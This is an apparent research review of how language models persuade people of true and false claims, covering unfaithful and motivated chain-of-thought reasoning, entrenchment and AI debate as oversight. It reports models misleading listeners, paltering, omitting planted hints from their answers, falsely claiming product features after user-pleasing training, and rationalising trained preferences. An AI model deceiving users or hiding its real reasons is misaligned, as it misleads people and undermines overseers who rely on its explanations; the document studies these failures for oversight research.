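People choosing between two quiz answers often know more about the subject than people who are unsure about a conspiracy theory. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave participants ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. Others could chat about each question with a person or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a random draw for each question decided whether the partner argued for the right or wrong answer. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded.

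Participants chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong, a gap of 43 points. About 40 of those points would exist without any argument from Claude. People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time, so they would have agreed with a right answer in 70.2% of cases and with a wrong one in 29.8%.

A fairer baseline is the accuracy of people who worked alone. Compared with that, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders changed it by 7.8 points in each direction. In a second study with different questions, DeepSeek-V3 raised accuracy by 8.3 points when arguing for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 for wrong ones.

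By these figures, both models were better at misleading people than at informing them. But in the first study, accuracy could rise by only 29.8 points, while it could fall by 70.2. Claude achieved 41% of the possible gain when it argued for the truth and 22% of the possible loss when it argued against it. By this measure, Claude was better at informing people than at misleading them. Liu and colleagues raise a similar problem with the ceiling and suggest using questions that people get right about half the time.

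Misleading people also became harder as the quiz went on. Claude's success with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while its success with right answers didn't change significantly. After participants stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer when Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later advice less often. A single conversation may therefore understate how much better a model would be at persuading a regular user of true claims than of false ones.

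Jones and colleagues had better-matched questions, which people answered correctly about half the time. They pooled 677 conversations in which a model disagreed with the participant and its track record couldn't have given it away. The model won people over 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong (p = 0.011). The gap depended on how confident people had been beforehand:

| Initial confidence | Success when arguing for the truth | Success when arguing for a falsehood |
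|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

These estimates, from a statistical model fitted after the fact, suggest that the truth advantage comes almost entirely from people who are confident and right, and therefore hard to talk out of their answer. That would explain why Costello and colleagues found such a small advantage, since they recruited only people who were unsure. It's not very reassuring, because people usually consult a chatbot about things they don't know. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in these experiments, where 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

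The conversation itself also seems to matter. In one experiment, some participants saw only a hint claiming that a particular answer was correct. Among those who never learned afterwards whether they had been right, true hints succeeded 25% of the time and false ones 32%, compared with 81% and 48% in conversation. So the true answers weren't simply more plausible at first glance. Presumably a conversation can expose the flaws in a bad argument. If so, better reasoning could help a model argue for true answers, by finding the good arguments for them, or for false ones, by hiding the flaws in the case for them.

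The last of the four experiments, in which people and GPT-5 each acted as persuaders in separate conversations, offers weak evidence for the second possibility. People succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a smaller gap that wasn't quite significant (p = 0.060). But the difference between the two gaps could also be due to chance.

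### A good argument for a false claim

An argument's success depends partly on the listener. An astronomer will reject even a well-constructed case that Mercury is the hottest planet, while someone who doesn't care may accept a muddled one. To learn whether reasoning helps models argue for false claims, we'd need to judge the arguments themselves.

Some false claims can't be argued for coherently. One question in the study by Jones and colleagues asks when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half the size it will have on day 10. The answer is day 9. Models that had to argue for day 5 conceded in 54% of conversations. On 11 of the 30 questions, no model conceded. Models conceded in 8.0% of conversations in which they defended a false answer, compared with 1 of 1,467 in which they defended a true one, so concessions probably contribute to the truth advantage. Without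 them, the 10-point gap in the pooled data falls just short of statistical significance.

GPT-5, which ran with low reasoning effort, never conceded in 702 conversations. On the same questions, its predecessor GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of the conversations in which it defended a false answer. When arguing for something false, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5, though the two models made outright false statements about equally often. Reasoning might help a model defend a false position consistently, but GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.5 in many other ways and may simply follow instructions better.

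Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, measured the quality of arguments separately from their success, using opinions instead of facts. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and contested questions, repeating each question five times and then rewording it. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave consistent answers, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then defended both sides of each question before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which picked a winner.

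All four models won more often when they defended what they believed, whether they faced an opponent or argued alone. But when GPT-5 compared a model's arguments for both sides of a question, without knowing which side the model believed, it usually preferred the argument that went against the model's belief. It judged these arguments clearer and more relevant, and they tended to cite more evidence.

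Carro and colleagues suggest an analogy with people, for whom lying takes effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories. The beliefs of the judge, Haiku, may be a simpler explanation for at least half of the puzzle. In about 85% of the debates in which both models argued at once, Haiku picked the same side of a question regardless of who was arguing, so it seems to have had beliefs of its own. Language models learn from similar text and may well share many beliefs. If Haiku tended to agree with the debaters' beliefs, the debaters would win more often when defending those beliefs, even with worse arguments.

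The strongest debater was the reasoning model o3, which won more than 70% of its debates. Its advantage when it argued for its beliefs was also among the largest. This is very weak evidence that reasoning makes sincere arguments more persuasive, because it comes from comparing one reasoning model with three other models on questions with no right answer.

People's beliefs had a less consistent effect on how well they argued. The human persuaders answered the questions themselves before Jones and colleagues told them which side to take. In the last conversation, those defending a false answer succeeded 43% of the time if they had initially believed it and 26% if they hadn't. Those defending a true answer succeeded 56% of the time if they had initially believed it and 74% if they hadn't. Overall, people were about as persuasive against their own answer as for it. It's harder to separate the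 effects of truth and belief for models, because the true answer is usually the one the model would give if asked neutrally.

A written chain of thought can make a wrong answer look well supported. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) gives the example of a model answering a question about the girl in Green Day's song "21 Guns". The model first placed the song on the wrong album, *American Idiot*, and the rest of its reasoning was consistent with that mistake. Weak judges, such as the small model Qwen3-8B, accepted more answers when they could read the reasoning, and in most cases their judgments became less accurate. The reasoning was produced to reach a correct answer, so a chain of thought can mislead judges even when it isn't meant to persuade them.

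Nobody seems to have had one model write false arguments with thinking on and off, then asked people or other models to rate their quality. The closest test is the quiz experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which thinking slightly lowered a persuader's success when the listener saw only the finished message. Every argument was false, so the experiment measures the change in $E_F$ but not in $E_T$. If thinking left true arguments as persuasive as before, or made them more persuasive, the truth advantage grew by a few points.

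### Ability and willingness

A model can fail to persuade people of a falsehood because it can't make a good case or because it won't try. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) introduced a way to measure whether a model tries, separately from how well it argues. A separate model reads each message and scores it 0 if none of it is an attempt to persuade the user in the assigned direction, 1 if some of it is, and 2 if all of it is. The score doesn't depend on whether the claim is true or whether the user changed their mind.

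Costello and colleagues used this measure to identify the conversations in which the model made a real attempt to persuade. In this setting, OpenAI's safeguards did not make GPT-4o less likely to argue for the conspiracy theory. The standard version did so in 97% of conversations, exactly as often as the version without safeguards, and was not significantly less persuasive.

In the third experiment, the prompt told the standard GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments, and no longer gave it permission to invent evidence. The share of false claims in its case for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Its persuasive effect fell from 11.9 points to 4.6 when it argued for the theories, but only from 12.9 to 11.0 when it argued against them, and the smaller drop could be chance. This left a truth advantage of more than 6 points, with no change to the model itself.

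Part of this came from willingness. In 14.8% of the conversations the model didn't argue for the theory, often because it started listing facts and ended up on the other side, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. If $c$ is the share of conversations in which the model does as instructed, its overall effect is

$$E = c\,E_{\text{tried}} + (1-c)\,E_{\text{did not try}}$$

With $E = 4.55$, $c = 0.852$ and $E_{\text{did not try}} = -14.4$, the effect of the genuine attempts is about 7.8 points. Persuasion fell by 7.3 points, of which roughly 4 came from weaker arguments and 3 from the model not trying. By this estimate both mattered, though Costello and colleagues put more weight on the refusals. The weaker arguments may account for more than 4 points, because the model probably went along with the request more often when there were true facts to support the theory.

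The remaining attempts still worked to some extent. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the instructed model raised belief by 5.1 points. An instruction to be accurate restricts a model's individual claims much more than the conclusion it argues for. A model can mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which researchers call paltering. The longer of the two invented messages about Mercury is an example.

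This experiment was not preregistered, and its participants were on average 11 years younger than those in the first two. The instruction is also easy to remove, and the model can still make the arguments it rules out if someone writes a different prompt.

Even without such an instruction, GPT-5.2 argued for the theories in only 21.4% of the conversations where it was asked to, while the other three models nearly always did. It argued against them in 62.5% and declined outright in most of the rest. As a result, belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, even though the prompt allowed it to invent evidence.

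GPT-5.2's refusals to promote falsehoods give it a very large truth advantage in ordinary use, but we don't know how persuasive it would be if it complied. This matters for safety because someone with enough access may be able to train the refusals away. The method FAR.AI used on GPT-4o is meant to do that while preserving the model's capabilities. The correction in the first experiment, by contrast, acts on the listener after the fact, and would be needed whether or not the model refused and however persuasive it could be.

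Reasoning could also affect how willing models are to argue for false claims. When Yuan and colleagues made models deliberate, the models recommended honesty more often, and a model that thinks before it answers may be more likely to notice that it's being asked to mislead someone. It would then show a larger truth advantage in everyday use, even if it argued for false claims just as well when it complied.

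## Detecting reasoning that justifies a conclusion already chosen

A model that argues for a false answer, such as "D, Mercury" to a question about the hottest planet, may have misreported its reasons, argued towards a conclusion it already favoured, or made a mistake.

- The question sheet carried a note saying "the answer is D", and without the note the model would have chosen Venus. Its reasoning trace leaves the note out and explains that Mercury is closest to the Sun. This trace is unfaithful, because it misreports what drove the answer.
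- Training has taught the model to agree with users, and this user hopes the answer is Mercury. In its trace the model considers Venus's thick atmosphere, waves it away as a special case and settles on D. The trace may be a faithful record, but what it records is motivated reasoning.
- The model reasons that planets nearer the Sun are hotter, never thinks of the atmosphere, and answers D. This is an honest mistake.

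*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) distinguishes faithfulness, which is whether a model "says what it thinks", from motivated reasoning, which is whether it "thinks what it wants to think". A reasoning trace can be both unfaithful and motivated.

All three traces could contain nearly the same sentences about Mercury, so reading one trace often won't show which kind it is. Changing the conditions helps more. If the answer switches to Venus when the experimenter removes the note, the note influenced the answer and the trace should have mentioned it. If the user now hopes for Venus and the model treats the atmosphere as decisive, its standards depend on the conclusion. And a model that made an honest mistake should change its answer once someone tells it about the atmosphere.

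### Explanations that leave out the real cause

Turpin and colleagues ran the first of these tests in 2023, on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They reordered the options in a set of example questions so that the right answer was always A. The models then often picked A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed explanations that never mentioned the pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes both that experiment and a 2025 Anthropic study that put a hint, in the form of a suggested answer, into the prompts of reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

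More recent results separate the trace from the finished answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, which answered 498 exam questions containing misleading hints. In 10,506 cases a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4% of these, the trace acknowledged the hint but the answer did not. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), which draws on the same data, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its traces and in none of its answers. Someone who reads only the answer would see a justification with the real reason removed. (A low rate isn't always good news, since a model that kept quiet about the hint in both places would score zero.)

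Models also do this when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which leading models could answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" At least one of the two explanations must therefore support a wrong answer. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* concludes that reasoning models are more faithful than ordinary ones, though still far from reliable. That conclusion comes from comparing models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

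*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of several models. Before a model had written any of its chain of thought, a probe could predict whether the model would rationalise a hinted answer without acknowledging the hint. The probe did this as well as a language model that read the entire chain of thought, and a probe applied after the reasoning did better. This suggests that the written argument often contributes less to the answer than it appears to, though it doesn't prove that the model had already decided, because a probe can pick up a leaning.

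### Training a model to want one answer and telling it to choose another

Howe and Carroll deliberately created motivated reasoning by training a model to have a preference and then giving it instructions that conflicted with that preference. They used Llama 3 8B, a small model, in five settings. In one, training rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, training rewarded one side of a choice, either between a safe option and a risky one or between a smaller benefit now and a larger one later.

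In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every training question, giving its reasoning at the start of each. The training then favoured the highest-scoring response over the lowest-scoring one. The researchers did not directly reward biased reasoning. Afterwards, they gave the model new questions and written principles that required the opposite of what it had learned.

In all five settings, the model followed the principles less often as training progressed, and its reasoning increasingly distorted them to fit the trained choice. One model had principles that favoured long-term benefit but recommended the immediate reward, partly on the grounds that it might not need the later one in a year. Another justified writing a racist essay as good for society, because the essay would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism.

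Misunderstanding the principles is unlikely to fully explain these results, because an ordinary misreading wouldn't change direction to match the training. In the paired settings, a model trained to prefer safe options gave reasons to play safe when the principles called for risk, and a model trained to prefer risky options did the reverse.

The prompt may have encouraged the behaviour, though. In the four choice settings, Howe and Carroll asked the model to say which answer it thought was correct before working through the principles, which is close to asking for a justification. When they told it to follow the principles rigorously instead, it complied more often, but in most settings compliance still fell as training went on.

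To measure the change, they had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score each response from 1 (fully genuine reasoning) to 5 (fully motivated). They gave this judge the principles, the question and the reasoning, with a list of warning signs such as logical jumps and vague statements. One of the researchers then scored 50 responses by hand. The two scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within a point of each other in 46.

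They also grouped the scores into 1–2 and 3–5 and calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two raters agree 90% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa is $(0.9-0.5)/(1-0.5) = 0.8$. Howe and Carroll got 0.80, which is high. But the 50 responses all came from one round of training in one setting, one author rated them, and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

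The justifications also misled a small model that was checking for violations, while a stronger one was rarely fooled.

The model wrote out its reasoning throughout, so this experiment shows the effect of a conflict between reward and instructions, not the effect of reasoning. Ordinary reasoning training rewards correct answers and doesn't have to create such a conflict, but training a model to please users could create one whenever the pleasing answer is false.

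### Does reasoning entrench a first opinion?

A preference doesn't have to come from a reward. An early guess can also shape everything a model writes after it. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes this as lock-in. In its simplified account, the model draws a first hypothesis $h_0$ and then generates every later step from a distribution that depends on it:

$$R_t \sim P(\,\cdot \mid q, h_0, R_1, \dots, R_{t-1})$$

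where $q$ is the question and $R_t$ is the next piece of reasoning. Steps that contradict $h_0$ become improbable.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, devised a test for this that doesn't require knowing the right answer. Someone who expects to become more confident after further thought ought to be more confident already. A rational reasoner's first opinion therefore shouldn't predict which way the opinion will move. He and colleagues estimated the slope $M$ in

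$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = M\,b_{\text{before}} + \beta_0 + \varepsilon$$

where $b$ is the model's expressed belief from 0 to 1, as rated by GPT-4o. With $M = 0.05$, a model that starts at 0.8 moves 0.03 further upwards per step than one that starts at 0.2. Random error in the first rating would push $M$ below zero, so a positive value is fairly convincing.

Across six models, three kinds of task and three prompts, $M$ was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with a chain of thought. Telling models to think critically hardly helped. In forecasting, where predictions could later be checked against events, models made worse predictions in set-ups with more entrenchment.

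He and colleagues didn't systematically study reasoning training, but their six models include DeepSeek-V3 and R1. These are their scores without a special prompt:

| Task | V3 (ordinary model) | R1 (reasoning model) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Contested opinions | 0.116 | 0.050 |
| Reviewing academic papers | 0.103 | 0.068 |

R1 was less entrenched on all three tasks, the opposite of what we'd expect if reasoning training increased entrenchment. But the scores are per step of reasoning, so a model that takes more steps could still drift further overall.

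In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (Shen and Yao, 2026), two Qwen3 models answered questions directly and then again with a full chain of thought. When the direct answer was wrong, the models repeated it after reasoning in 26% to 62% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. These percentages include both entrenchment and ignorance, since a model that doesn't know a fact may get it wrong both times. Some questions also offered few options, which makes it easier to repeat an answer by chance.

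The same study found a bias towards later answers. When Qwen3-8B's answer partway through its reasoning differed from its final one, the researchers showed it both answers, unlabelled and in balanced order, and asked it to choose. It picked the final answer more than 95% of the time. On exam questions where only the earlier answer was right, it chose that answer 6.7% of the time. So a model can abandon a correct answer and then favour the wrong one it reached after longer reasoning.

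The best evidence that reasoning reduces entrenchment comes from *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026). The researchers gave models general rules about made-up things, then added facts one at a time that either supported the current conclusion or overturned it. A model might learn that kitylus normally glow and that Atool is a kitylu, and conclude that Atool glows. If it then learns that Atool is an exception, it should withdraw the conclusion. The researchers measured how much more accurate each model was after supporting facts than after contrary ones.

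Turning thinking on cut Qwen3-32B's gap from 67 percentage points to 1 on problems about rules with exceptions, and from 30 points to 7 on problems about properties inherited within a family tree of categories. Only the thinking mode changed, so this is direct evidence about reasoning, but it comes from a single model. GPT-5-mini, another reasoning model, had a gap of 67 points on the first type of problem. It identified 95% of the contrary facts as weakening the conclusion but revised its answer only 20% of the time.

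Thinking helped less with judgement calls. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested models from four companies on 30 management decisions, each with and without an irrelevant detail that sways people. The biases tested included confirmation bias and escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep backing a past decision. Reasoning models were slightly more affected than their non-reasoning counterparts, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.157). For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, the study compared the same model with thinking on and off, and more thinking didn't reliably reduce bias in either.

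Kraishan's study tested only five decisions per bias, so it could have missed a moderate improvement. GPT-5.1 also wrote fewer than 120 tokens of reasoning on average, whatever limit the researcher set. The contrast with *DERELAB* still makes sense, because a model working through explicit rules can check whether its first answer breaks one, whereas a management decision offers no such check.

### Chain of thought and empty rhetoric

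Reasoning can also make an answer sound better supported without making it more informative. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. They tested models in 2,400 scenarios in which an assistant gives advice or recommends a product, both with and without telling the models to reason first. They then used OpenAI's o3-mini to check the replies for four faults.

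Chain-of-thought reasoning consistently increased empty rhetoric, which is fluent language with no substance, and paltering, which is the use of true statements to mislead. For GPT-4o-mini, empty rhetoric rose by 20.9% and paltering by 11.5%. Most models used fewer vague qualifiers such as "studies suggest" when they reasoned. Unverified claims rose by 16.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but declined for two other models.

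This experiment varied reasoning within each model, but most of the models date from 2024 and had no reasoning training. The faults are also hard to recognise. Human raters agreed only slightly more often than chance (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18), although o3-mini matched the majority view in 70–90% of cases.

Training to please users had a much larger effect in the same study. Llama 3 8B played a shop assistant helping a customer who wanted a product with a particular feature. When the model had information that the feature was absent, it claimed the feature was present in 11.8% of cases before this training and 67.9% afterwards. When it had no information either way, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Its internal estimates of what was true changed far less than its claims did, so the training seems to have made it less likely to report those estimates truthfully, rather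 than making the estimates much worse. If a new model justifies false conclusions more often than its predecessor, this part of post-training is a more likely cause than reasoning.

### What readers make of the justifications

People who see a reasoning trace often can't check it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recreated this situation with high school graduates and difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each participant judged eight of R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned money for correct judgments. The shares for wrong answers below follow from the paper's accuracy figures.

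| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Explanation arguing that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. The table only partly supports this. The full trace raised acceptance by 15 points for right answers and by about 2 for wrong ones, so it seems to have carried some useful information. The one-sided explanation fits their conclusion better. Only the arguments for and against made people more likely to reject wrong answers. However, with 25 people in each group, differences of a few points mean little.

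R1's task was to answer correctly, so the errors in its wrong traces were presumably mostly unintentional. A trace written to defend a fixed conclusion might mislead readers more.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether persuasive wording affects people's decisions. In the study, 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

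People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone (p = 0.03). Stronger wording did not increase reliance further, and reliance declined with the most extreme version. None of the explanations made people's decisions more accurate (p = 0.44). An exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. This differs from Palod and colleagues' result for full traces, perhaps because GPT-4o's short explanations gave readers less to evaluate. Neither study varied how much a model reasoned.

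### More justifications or better ones?

Howe and Carroll's scores rose because a small model's reasoning became more visibly biased, so the scores don't show whether a more capable model writes better justifications. A very skilful justification might even score low, because the judge would classify it as genuine reasoning.

In quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 made misleading statements more often than GPT-4.5 did, but it didn't make outright false statements more often. This hints at growing skill in arguing for a position, though reasoning may not be the cause.

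A measure of sophistication would have to fix the conclusion in advance, for example with a planted hint, so that no one has to guess whether the reasoning was motivated. It would then compare the same model with thinking on and off, using justifications of equal length, since longer text persuades some model listeners even when it has no content. One simple score is the increase in how often readers accept a wrong answer:

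$$S = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{answer and justification}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{answer alone})$$

The one-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' study score about 5 points by this measure. To distinguish quality from quantity, $S$ has to be an average per justification, with a separate count of how often the model gives one.

Even then, $S$ shows only that a justification works, and crude tricks may work too. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) analysed 57 features of the explanations that AI systems gave to human quiz partners. The features that best predicted a correct answer included how well the explanation reflected the question's meaning and how coherent its reasoning was. People's choices depended more on surface features, such as quotations and words that also appeared in the question. A model could therefore raise $S$ by quoting the question more often. To count as more sophisticated,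 its justifications would also have to hold up better when experts check them for omitted evidence and faulty steps.

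## Using debate between models to help a judge find the truth

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people became more likely to reject a model's wrong answers only when they saw both an argument for the answer and an argument against it. Debate applies this idea by having two models argue for opposing answers while a less capable judge, either a person or another model, decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. If better reasoning makes models more persuasive, debate might keep that harmless, because each model's opponent would become more persuasive too.

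### How a debate works

A debate about the hottest planet could go as follows:

1. The organiser assigns Venus to one model and Mercury to the other.
2. Each model writes an opening argument without seeing the other's. The first explains that Venus's thick atmosphere traps heat. The second points out that Mercury gets more than three times as much sunlight.
3. Each model reads the other's opening and replies. The first can now add that Mercury's day side reaches only 430 °C, compared with about 465 °C on Venus.
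4. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer.

If the organiser is also training the models, the one that convinced the judge gets a reward.

Debate relies on the claim that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. The model arguing for Mercury has to keep all its statements consistent with a false conclusion, while its opponent needs to find only one serious flaw. If the claim is true, arguing for the truth is the surest way to win. But the reward goes to whichever model convinces the judge, so debate favors the truth only if the claim holds for that particular judge, subject and time limit.

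Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and no opponent replies. The judge can often ask questions. In most experiments, researchers make the model argue for the wrong answer half the time. In a variant called open consultancy, the model defends its own answer, which is closer to how people use a chatbot.

### A simple model of the judge

Suppose the honest side's case has strength $h$ and the dishonest side's has strength $d$, and the judge starts with no opinion. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge picks the right answer. A simple model sets the log-odds of a right answer equal to the difference in strength:

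$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = h - d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(h-d)}}$$

When the two sides are equally strong, the judge is right half the time. A lead of 0.4 for the honest side gives 60% accuracy, and a lead of 0.8 gives 69%. If better reasoning strengthens both sides equally, accuracy doesn't change. Reasoning helps the judge only if it increases the truth advantage by strengthening the honest side more.

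In consultancy, the judge hears only one adviser, so no opposing argument cancels out its influence. The judge's log-odds of answering correctly are $h$ when the adviser is right and $-d$ when it is wrong. The table starts from $h = 1.4$ and $d = 1.0$, then adds 1 to each.

| | Judge's accuracy before | Judge's accuracy after both strengths rise by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 60% | 60% |
| Consultancy, adviser right | 80% | 92% |
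| Consultancy, adviser wrong | 27% | 12% |
| Consultancy, average | 54% | 52% |

The average hardly moves, but a wrong adviser now misleads the judge 88% of the time instead of 73%.

Chess Elo ratings use the same formula with a different unit. Reedi used Elo ratings to rank prompts for debaters in *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, and on that scale a lead of 0.4 is about 70 points. The formula leaves out a lot. For example, it treats the two cases as independent, whereas a good rebuttal can destroy the other side's argument.

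### Training debaters to win

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to debate by finding that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Debaters counted as more persuasive if they won more often when arguing equally for right and wrong answers. In consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer without an opponent, more persuasion had the opposite effect. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes this kind of experiment. The debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hadn't, and they could support their claims with quotations that the system had checked against the text.

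In the log-odds model, extra persuasive skill must have added more to $h$ than to $d$. The checked quotations may explain why, since a story usually contains better quotations for the right answer. Debate has less of an advantage when the judge can also read the passage, so part of the original gain probably came from debaters supplying evidence that the judge lacked.

Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by choosing among their draft arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which also used questions about stories, trained the models themselves to win. Judges became about 4 points more accurate.

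Reedi compared optimizing prompts for persuasion with optimizing them for truth, leaving the model itself unchanged. A tournament started with 35 prompts in seven styles, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. Each round eliminated the weaker half of each style, and a language model wrote variations on the rest. One version of the tournament kept prompts that won debates, regardless of the truth. The other kept pairs of prompts that helped the judge reach the right answer. After 20 rounds, the prompts selected for persuasion did at least as well on new questions as those selected for truth. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), a paper on the same method, reports that the drop in performance from training questions to new ones was up to 13.94% smaller with persuasion.

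I'd be careful with both results. According to Reedi's method section, persuasion prompts were scored by how often they won and truth prompts by the judge's accuracy, so a drop in one isn't comparable with a drop in the other.

The thesis also reports a strong correlation (0.89) between a prompt's rating and the judge's accuracy, but the prompts included a group that Reedi deliberately kept bad, which would inflate the correlation. In one run, prompts based on deception overtook those based on rationality in the last two rounds, so longer training might have favoured tricks over good arguments.

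### People as judges

Two studies tested debate on people who already had an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants acted as judges, deciding whether claims about the disease were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The debaters and the adviser were all GPT-4o and had relevant sources to cite. The judges could question them over three rounds.

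In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific and technological topics such as mirror life, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and adviser. The experiments involved 507 people in all, and each person took part only once. The debaters had no private evidence, and each turn was limited to 100 words.

| Study | Procedure | Right before | Right after |
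|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate raised accuracy by 6.9 points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3. Debate finished 10 points ahead, mostly because of people with mainstream views, among whom the lead was 15.2 points. The lead among sceptics was 4.7 points, which could be chance (p = 0.2, although a figure caption in the paper gives p < 0.01).

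The average change in consultancy was small because two large changes nearly offset each other. In the combined published subgroups, judges went from 62% right to 84% when the adviser was right, and from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. These figures allow a rough test of the log-odds model. The right adviser raised the judges' log-odds of being correct by about 1.17 and the wrong one lowered them by 0.96, a lead of 0.21 for the honest side. Adding 0.21 to the log-odds of the debate group's initial accuracy, 63.2%, predicts 68% after the debate, close to the actual 70.1%. This is only one data set, and the calculation treats all judges as alike, but it supports the idea that most of the persuasion in a debate cancels out.

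In the study by Carro and colleagues, the gain from debate was larger (p = 0.028), and consultancy again had no benefit. But the debate group happened to start 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve. The percentages fit groups of about 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, the final 9-point difference between debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance. The improvement within the debate group is better evidence than the comparison between groups.

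### Models as judges

People are too slow and expensive to judge millions of training examples, so developers would want a model to do it. Results for model judges are much less consistent. Rahman and colleagues found that model judges were right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about the same as people, and 78.5% when the prompt gave them the background and beliefs of a human judge. Carro and colleagues tried eight models on their own questions. These are the results for six of them without any special prompt:

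| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of these models already knew the answers, so debate had more room to lower their accuracy than to raise it. This makes the contrast with people less clear than it looks. To address this, the researchers told the judges in the prompt to hold a true or false general belief about the subject. Starting from about 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10 points and GPT-4o gained 7, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. However, a model that sticks to a belief from its prompt may just be following instructions.

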